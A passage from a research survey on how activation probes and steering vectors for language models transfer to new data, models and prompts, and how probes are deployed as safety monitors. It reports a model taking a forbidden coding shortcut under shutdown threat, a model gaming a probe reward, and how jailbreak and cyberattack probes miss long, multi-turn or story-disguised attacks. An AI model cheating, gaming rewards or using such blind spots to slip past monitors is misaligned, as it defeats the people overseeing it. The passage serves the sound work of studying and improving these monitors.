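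Experiments on how vectors and probes are fitted support the same explanation. Yu and colleagues built one vector from 80 answer pairs where the model preferred the correct answer, and another from 80 where it preferred the wrong one. Both vectors were averages of the correct answer minus the wrong answer, but they pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection. Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable answer as the positive example. A probe trained this way can still learn to pick correct answers. On science questions, the answer that Qwen2.5-7B's probe ranked highest was correct 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

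### Opposite effects on single examples

Reversals on single examples are much better documented, and they don't require new data. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviours such as agreeing with the user or accepting correction. For each dataset, they used as the steering vector the mean difference between activations at the answer that shows the behaviour and activations at the answer that doesn't. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line relating steering strength to the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. The slope, which they call steerability, is negative if steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

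In several datasets, almost half of the examples had a negative slope, although the questions came from the same source as those used to fit the vector. The answer format was part of the reason. Tan and colleagues had randomised which option, A or B, showed the behaviour, so that the vector didn't favour a letter. The model was still easier to steer when the behaviour appeared under one of the letters, and that letter differed between datasets. Such biases explained a large share of the variation in some datasets but little in others, so most of the variation in many datasets still has no known cause.

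To test transfer, the researchers added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. A vector fitted under one set of instructions generally still worked under another, though usually less well. Across datasets, steerability on the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama-2-7B and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but this relationship was weak (the difference in behaviour and the quality of transfer had correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). It is also inconvenient, because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour the models don't already show.

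Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations. For each training question, one answer's activations are subtracted from the other's, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two questions in one dataset give differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and two in another give (1, 3) and (1, −3). The average is (1, 0) in both datasets. Each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the average in the first dataset but only 0.32 in the second, so the second average describes neither of its questions well.

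On 36 of these datasets, steering was more reliable where the individual differences agreed better with the average. It was also more reliable where the two classes of activation were further apart along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is a correlation across datasets, so it doesn't establish the cause. The agreement between the individual differences and their average is easy to compute before steering, but it describes only the training data and can be high on one corpus and low on another.

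### When the test setting determines the effect

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that when a vector fitted on one corpus has little effect on another, the vector is often not the cause. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, and tried to steer the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. The four cues were a Stanford professor's opinion, hidden metadata, a hint about how to trick the grader, and an improper insider tip.

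Their main vector was the mean difference between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that didn't. They measured how much steering changed the share of responses that mentioned the cue, which equals the share that gained a mention minus the share that lost one.

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. With the professor cue, the share of responses containing a mention rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, by 10 on the reasoning benchmark BBH and by 6 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. These are net changes. On GPQA, steering added a mention to 22% of responses but removed one from 16%. On MMLU, it added one to 29% and removed one from 3%.

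Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer by applying vectors fitted on each cue to every other cue, and vectors fitted on each dataset to every other dataset. They compared each transferred effect with the same vector's effect on the cue or dataset it was fitted on, and with the effect on the new cue or dataset of a vector fitted there. The table gives the correlations across all three models.

| Transfer between | Correlation with the training setting's own effect | Correlation with the test setting's own effect |
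|---|---|---|
| Cues, on GPQA | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Datasets, with the professor cue | 0.22 | 0.97 |

A vector's effect on the dataset it was fitted on barely predicted its effect on other datasets. In Qwen-3.5 9B, for example, vectors fitted on BBH and MMLU had almost no effect on those datasets but raised mentions on GPQA.

Part of the high correlation with the test setting is an artefact. Both effects in each comparison are measured on the same test questions and against the same unsteered responses, so chance fluctuations move them together. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for cues and 0.75 for datasets. Smaller samples are noisier, which also lowers the correlations, and after correcting for this noise, both were consistent with 1. The correction is imprecise for cues, where the settings differed little.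 The result for datasets comes from only nine combinations of model and dataset, one of which (MMLU on Gemma-3 12B) had a far larger effect than the rest.

In Gemma-3 12B, the steering vector from BBH worked on MMLU even though it was almost perpendicular to the vector from MMLU, with a cosine of 0.04. Nguyen and colleagues also optimised vectors to produce suitable responses, and these had similar effects to the mean-difference vectors despite being nearly perpendicular to them. A low cosine between two steering vectors, as between two probes, is therefore a poor sign that they will behave differently.

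These results suggest a simple check before blaming a direction for a failed transfer, which is to fit a vector on the new data and see whether that works any better. Tan and colleagues express the comparison as a ratio:

effect on B of the vector from A / effect on B of the vector from B.

Suppose a vector raises some behaviour by 20 points on A but only 2 on B. If a vector fitted on B raises it by 18 points there, the ratio is 0.11 and the old direction is the problem. If the vector fitted on B also achieves only 2 points, the ratio is 1, and the old direction works as well as one fitted for the purpose. The model may respond weakly to steering on B, or the layer or method may be unsuitable. (When the second effect is close to zero, the ratio is mostly noise, so both effects need reporting.)

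Nguyen and colleagues don't establish why some settings respond more than others. They applied each vector at the layer a probe had selected on its training setting, so differences between settings are confounded with differences between layers. Layer choice is unlikely to explain all the variation, since vectors from the three datasets had comparable effects on the same test data despite being applied at layers 3, 10 and 15 of Gemma-3 12B. Across the four cues on GPQA, a higher AUROC for detecting mentions wasn't associated with a larger steering effect.

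More mentions of the cue don't always mean more faithful reasoning. The intervention had a positive average effect on both MMLU and GPQA, but achieved its purpose mainly on MMLU. Among responses that followed the cue, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31% to 5% on MMLU, but only from 39% to 37% on GPQA with the professor cue. Most of the extra mentions with that cue on GPQA therefore came in responses that hadn't followed it.

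### Function vectors and prompt templates

Transfer is easier when only the wording of a prompt changes. A function vector captures a task, such as naming a word's opposite. To compute one, researchers record a model's activations after several correct examples of the task and subtract its activations after incorrect ones. Adding the vector to the model's activations can make it do the task without examples. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, fitted such vectors on one wording of each task and applied them to seven others, for 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

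The table shows some of the results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Accuracy on the same template | Accuracy on other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Plural of a noun | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Opposite of a word | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Capital of a country | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Past tense of a verb | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| English to Spanish | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Across the nine tasks on which steering worked in this model, accuracy fell by an average of about four points. Steering almost never made a model worse than it was without examples or steering. These figures somewhat overstate how well steering would work in practice, because Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength, which a user with a new template wouldn't know.

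Nadaf attributes most failed transfers to weak vectors. A vector's accuracy on its own template correlated with its accuracy on other templates (0.80 to 0.93), and a few poor source templates account for the large drop in Spanish. This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues, who found that the training setting hardly mattered. But Nadaf's source and target templates always share a task, and some tasks are much easier to steer than others, so a high score on the source template also indicates that the target is easy to steer. Separating the effect of vector quality from that of task difficulty would require comparing good and poor source templates within each task.

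The cosine between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% of the variance in transfer beyond what the task explained. Transfer was no better between templates of the same style, such as two questions, than between templates of different styles.

### Cheating under pressure

Interventions can transfer less well to a new scenario than to new wording. A June 2026 post, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, tested Gemma-2-2B in scenarios where it had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. The model could solve the problem honestly or use a forbidden shortcut. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small model, the two language models that judged cheating agreed only moderately, and automated screening on the forum LessWrong rejected the post.

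Probes on the model's activations before it answered predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the training and test data covered the same conditions, but were close to chance at every layer when tested on a condition absent from training. They had probably learned to detect conditions in which cheating was common, much as the essay probes could score well by identifying the corpus.

Suppression used two other probes, fitted on activations from the written responses. Subtracting their directions at every token didn't consistently reduce cheating. In five of six tests, the cheating rate changed by no more than 10 percentage points under either judge, and the one large drop appeared under only one judge. Each test had 30 to 50 responses, which is enough to rule out a large effect everywhere but not a moderate effect in one condition. Nobody tested whether the suppression probes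 recognised conditions, so the other probes' poor transfer is only a possible cause of this failure.

Some directions from outside the coding scenarios transferred. One came from the mean difference between stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation. In seven of nine conditions, cheating was 14 to 52 points higher when this direction was added than when it was subtracted. The direction had no effect on a shortcut that required inserting a row into a database, which the unsteered model used only 8% of the time. Subtracting the story direction often reduced cheating, so the probe directions can't have failed just because they were subtracted.

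In the same post, the average effect of another direction also appears to reverse between scenarios. Adding a "calm and confident" direction, also taken from stories, raised cheating from 26% to 44% in one scenario and lowered it from 46% to 8% in another. With 50 responses per condition, the fall is statistically clear, but the rise is only borderline.

In the second scenario, steering in the opposite direction lowered cheating even further, to 0%. If the effect had simply reversed, this would have raised cheating. The interventions may instead have disrupted whatever led the model to cheat in that scenario, which could be tested by steering with random vectors of the same length. Without results for both signs of steering, a general disruption is easy to mistake for a reversed effect.

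### A bias direction in a reasoning model

Changing the model can also remove an effect. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar used probe directions to steer models on questions that invite reasoning errors, such as ignoring how common something is. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the steering strength from +5 to −5 raised the share of answers with the error from 31% to 69%. When they applied the same procedure to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, the share varied by only 5 percentage points and didn't rise or fall steadily with steering strength.

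A probe could still separate the two kinds of question in the reasoning model's activations, so a lack of information doesn't explain the failure. The model also still gave the tempting wrong answer to about a quarter of all questions in the benchmark, which left enough wrong answers for the intervention to change.

The reasoning model may no longer use this direction when it answers, or the push may have been too weak. Liu and Sreedhar used the same numerical strengths in both models, but a push of a given length disturbs a model with larger activations less. In an additional test, steering again had no effect on the answers and barely changed the reasoning model's token probabilities on the prompt. Liu and Sreedhar don't rule out that a calibrated intervention would work. Matching the strength by its effect on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did when comparing directions, would help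 determine whether the model doesn't use the direction or the push was too weak.

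## Using probes in deployed systems

The harm from poor transfer depends on how a developer uses the probe. A probe used as a monitor misses cases or raises false alarms. If the probe's reading triggers an action, such as blocking a request, the system acts on the wrong inputs. A steering vector built from the probe's direction may change a behaviour other than the intended one. If the probe's score is used as a training reward, the model learns to do whatever raises that score.

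### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. A probe reuses activations that the model already computes, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify each request.

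Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. They also tested them on jailbreaks and on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, in which a harmful request sat beside large amounts of ordinary code. They chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

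| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless multi-turn security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
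| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, which hides a short harmful request in a long prompt. If the request has 100 tokens that score +10 each and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still averages over the whole prompt and missed 88% of the long-prompt attacks.

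Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request but causes more false positives, because a long prompt gives harmless text more chances to score high. If each of 90,000 separate ten-token stretches had a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold, the probe would flag 59% of harmless prompts. One tested design, which used the highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned features, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

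Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and takes the highest. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it wasn't trained on any long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much to train. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, tried about 2,500 designs and found a similar one with similar accuracy.

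The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become harmful over several messages, even though the training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Pairing the probe with a larger classifier recovers some of this accuracy. The paired system accepts requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide, so the evidence for the cost saving is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. The language model also can't correct the probe's mistakes when a score falls outside the two thresholds.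 Under the averaging probe, most long attacks would probably score below the lower threshold and be accepted.

### Why a good AUROC doesn't fix a threshold

Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 3 for harmful ones. The AUROC is about 0.98, and a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of harmless requests and catches 91% of harmful ones. If every score is 1 higher on a new corpus, the AUROC stays at 0.98, but the same threshold flags 26% of harmless requests. If every score is 1 lower, the threshold catches only 64% of harmful requests.

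False alarms matter more when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones, and a probe with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50,000 harmless ones. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms to use in practice.

In real probes too, a direction can transfer to a new domain when its threshold does not. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a direction for detecting compliance on every pairing of 20 domains, and the AUROC was at least 0.79 in all 380 transfers. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in the others, but the 95th percentile was 26% to 31%.

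Developers often set detection thresholds on curated prompts, which differ from what users type. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of jailbreak detectors to give 5% false alarms on curated instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of these prompts. Another detector, which compares a prompt with stored examples at each layer, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% across four models. Setting the thresholds on real prompts controlled false alarms better, but at those thresholds the detectors mostly missed some kinds of jailbreak, in some cases despite a high AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false-alarm rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each kind of attack.

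Setting a threshold also requires enough harmless examples. Suppose a developer sets it at the highest score among n independent harmless examples. The true false-alarm rate can exceed p only if all n examples fall outside the top fraction p of harmless scores, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this risk below 5%, the developer needs 29 examples for a false-alarm limit of 10%, 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, applies the minimums of 29 and 59 and finds that one of its datasets, with 23 independent harmless cases, is too small for either limit.

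Having enough calibration examples doesn't help if they come from the wrong distribution. On another dataset in that study, a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% on the test data (14 of 75 cases). Chance alone would produce a result that bad less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration and test cases probably differed.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) examines the effect of changing the model separately from the effect of changing the prompts. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to reasoning models made by distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning. He fitted the probes on XSTest, where harmless and harmful prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"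 Distillation rotated the direction between the two class means by 30° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011.

New prompts degraded the probes' performance more than the new model did. At the default threshold, a predicted probability of one half, the probes would have blocked 29% to 42% of the ORBench requests that sound dangerous but are harmless on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The probes rarely flagged ordinary instructions, so they were partly detecting whether a request sounds harmful.

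A stricter threshold had the opposite problem of missing harmful prompts. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of those in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in ORBench. The final probes had trained on all of XSTest, and a probe usually gives more extreme scores to its own training examples. If the threshold came from those scores, part of the drop comes from overfitting rather than the change of corpus. The base models' AUROCs on ORBench were also only 0.67 to 0.84, so no threshold would have worked well there.

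*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a clearer case of probes that rank requests too poorly for any threshold to work well. Five probes separated harmful from harmless requests with AUROCs of at least 0.996, but scored between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs in which the harmless request closely matched the harmful one. At the original thresholds, each probe let through only 1 to 22 of the 70 harmless requests, so a system that blocked requests automatically would turn away most legitimate users whose questions resemble harmful ones. New thresholds chosen on matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%.

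### Steering and training with a probe

Labeling a monitor's alarms can reveal its errors, but steering can fail even when the probe classifies new data correctly. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, a logistic-regression probe for deception had an AUROC above 0.95 on a small set of new scenarios. Adding the probe's direction should have made the model more likely to judge an honest transcript deceptive. Instead, it made that judgment slightly less likely, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The shifts were less than a tenth of the normal difference between honest and deceptive transcripts, and there were only 54 examples, so the evidence for a reversal is weak, but the direction clearly did not steer as intended on data the probe classified well.

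Steering can also change how a model judges a situation without changing its behavior much. In the same study, adding a mean difference for high-stakes situations made the model judge ordinary conversations to be high-stakes. The shift was larger than the normal gap between its judgements of ordinary and high-stakes conversations. But when the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, a language model's rating of how high-stakes they were rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10, and the replies became less coherent. A developer who tested only the model's judgements would have concluded that the intervention worked.

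When a probe supplies a training reward, training changes the distribution of text that the probe has to score. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a model to write coding puzzles of suitable difficulty, defined as those a smaller model solves in one to three of eight attempts. Measuring this directly for every puzzle is slow, so they used a probe's prediction as the reward. Training raised the actual share of suitable puzzles from 10.1% to 20.0%. But 74% of the output then concerned a single topic, sorting order, whereas before training the most common topic had made up 32%.

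The reward did not measure variety, so the model could raise its score by repeating one kind of puzzle. Using the lower of two probes' scores as the reward reduced the most common topic's share to 69%, and the share of suitable puzzles fell to 17.3%. With a larger model as the solver, the same change lowered the most common topic's share from 67% to 54%. Wolf and colleagues also report a successful transfer to software repositories absent from training. In a single run, the share of suitable tasks rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, although the share of valid tasks fell from 84% to 75%.

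Their probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could not earn a higher reward by changing its own activations. A model can do this when the probe reads its activations during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works as a penalty.

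### Wider training data and selected directions

More varied training data helped truth probes and error probes transfer, but the benefit isn't the same in every case. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured the gain for three probes on Gemma-3-27B, which detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, first from a general description of each concept and then from a prompt that also listed each kind of conversation in the tests.

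| Probe | Change in AUROC from listing the kinds | AUROC when moved between kinds, synthetic data | AUROC when moved between kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | +0.03 to +0.11 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | at most +0.03 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | +0.14 to +0.18 for three of four writers | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The results in the last two columns explain those in the first. A probe fitted on one kind of high-stakes conversation works on the others, so listing them all adds less. Failures to follow instructions include unjustified refusals, contradictions of a supplied document, and answers to an earlier question. Training a probe on one of these does little to help it detect another. With the fourth writer, the gain for instructions was only 0.03.

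Checkervarty knew how the tests were built when writing the detailed prompts, so the gains depend on an accurate description of the traffic. A developer who lacks such a description can list the likely kinds of conversation, fit a probe on each, and test it on the others. Low scores mean that the probe needs training examples of every kind. Synthetic data gave higher scores than real data for all three concepts, so this test probably overestimates transfer to real users.

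Another remedy is to keep the training data but restrict the directions the probe can use. Yoo and Skapars tried to pick out the useful principal components of their roleplaying data without labeled examples from the new datasets. They had a language model rate how likely the contrast in each of the 100 largest components was to hold in other settings, then fitted the probe on only the 19 components that got the highest rating twice.

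This raised the AUROC on insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881 and on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.662. These gains close 78% and 25% of the gap to a probe whose components were chosen using labels from the new dataset, and about 76% and 21% of the gap to a probe trained directly on that dataset. Choosing the 19 components with the largest variance worked much less well on both datasets, so the ratings helped. The result comes from one model and one training set, and nobody has tested whether the selected components work better for steering.

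### Repairing errors with a probe

In one setting, a probe has improved a model's answers directly. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of randomly paired nouns and actions, followed by distracting text, and then asked which action was paired with one of the nouns. The models often named the wrong action. In these cases, a probe on the activations identified the right one about 32% of the time on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed actions.

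The repair acts only when the probe's answer differs from the model's. It subtracts the mean activation for the model's answer from the mean activation for the probe's answer, then adds a vector in the direction of the difference just before the model replies. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. The repair corrected between 10% and 67% of wrong answers, depending on the model, while a random vector of the same length corrected between 2% and 18%.

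Two differences may explain the contrast with the trivia experiments by Roy and colleagues, in which steering corrected nothing. Here the prompt contains the answer, so the task requires no factual knowledge, and the direction depends on the question instead of being fixed.

The repair also spoiled between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been correct, so its average effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If e is the error rate, r the share of errors repaired and s the share of correct answers spoiled, accuracy changes by

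e·r − (1 − e)·s.

Pythia-1.4B got 68% of questions wrong. The repair corrected 67% of its wrong answers and made 7% of its correct answers wrong, which gives a gain of 43 points. Qwen2.5-14B got only 11% wrong. The repair corrected 52% of its wrong answers and made 6% of its correct answers wrong, for a gain of less than one point. If those two rates stayed the same on easier questions, the repair would lower Qwen's accuracy once its error rate before the repair fell below about 10%.

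Ravulapalli and colleagues also froze probes and tested them on new vocabulary, new distracting prose and new amounts of distraction. They compared disagreement between the probe and the model with the model's own confidence as ways to detect errors. In all six models tested, the probe kept its advantage under each single change, with an average gain of 0.10 in AUROC. When two changes were combined, the probe kept its advantage in five models and lost it in the sixth. On the original data, however, the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities detected errors almost as well as the probe.

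This test covered only the detection of errors. Repairing them depends on choosing a suitable layer for each model. A second implementation, which fixed the layer in advance, corrected at most 19% of errors in four small models, and at most 38% even when it pushed towards the known correct answer.

### A test before deployment

Suppose a company wants its customer-support assistant to invent fewer answers. A probe estimates whether the next answer will be unsupported, and when its score passes a threshold, a steering vector pushes the model towards saying that it doesn't know. The company has labeled examples from six sources, and it can label real conversations until it has 300 supported and 100 unsupported answers. The table lists the steps for testing this system and the basis for each. Combining these steps into one test is a judgement.

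| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole corpora | Evidence: random splits overstated performance on essays, deception and medical errors |
| Freeze the probe, its layer and its scaling | Evidence: refitting can hide a failure or create one |
| Check the sign of the reading on labeled target examples | Evidence: probes for truth and deception have reversed on new data |
| Set the threshold on target examples | The acceptable false-alarm rate is a judgement, and the sample size follows from it |
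| Check the sign of the intervention separately | Evidence: accurate detectors have steered the wrong way |
| Compare with random directions | Evidence: random pushes also change answers |
| Measure side effects | Evidence that they occur, judgement about how much to accept |
| Set a rule for switching off | Judgement |

The company first fits the probe on five sources and tests it on the sixth, for each source in turn. Suppose the AUROCs are 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.46. The company has to look at each score, because the average of 0.87 looks acceptable even though the probe fails completely on one source. If a probe fitted on that source does well there, the activations contain a usable signal and wider training data may help. Once the company has used a source to improve the probe, that source can no longer serve as a test.

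The company then freezes the probe and scores the 400 real answers. An uninformative probe's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.033 on this sample, so an AUROC below 0.43 would be good evidence that the probe's reading is reversed. Suppose the AUROC is 0.95. The company will accept false alarms on at most 1% of supported answers, so it sets the threshold at the highest score among the 300 in the sample. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, this threshold catches only about 35 of the 100 unsupported answers, despite the high AUROC.

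Next, the company tests the steering vector on all 400 answers, regardless of the probe's score. Suppose that, among the 100 unsupported answers, steering makes the model admit ignorance in 38 new cases and stop admitting it in 4, a net gain of 34. Among the 300 supported answers, it replaces 12 with a refusal to answer. The company repeats the test with the vector's sign reversed, because if admissions of ignorance rose with either sign, that would suggest general disruption. It also tests 19 random vectors of the same length. If the steering vector were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19.

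These figures give an estimate of the whole system's effect. If 5% of answers are unsupported, 10,000 answers include 500 unsupported ones. The probe flags about 175 of them, and steering prevents about 60 invented answers. The probe also flags up to 95 of the 9,500 supported answers, and steering spoils about 4 of those. The estimate assumes that flagged answers respond to steering as other answers do, which the company can check by counting the results for flagged answers separately.

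The side-effect tests should cover the quality of ordinary replies, tasks unrelated to the intervention, and harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. The jailbreaks matter because Goyal and Daumé's steering against needless refusals made models more vulnerable to them in every case. The company has to decide how much loss to accept, preferably before it sees the results.

The company also needs a rule for switching the intervention off, because its customers' questions will change. It could label 300 randomly chosen supported answers every week and switch the steering off if the probe has flagged eight or more. If the true false-alarm rate is still 1%, the company would switch the steering off unnecessarily in about 1% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 5%, a weekly check has a 98% chance of detecting the rise. To find missed cases, the company needs to separately check answers that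 the probe did not flag. After any change to the model or its instructions, it should repeat the labeled tests and keep the steering off until both signs are right again.
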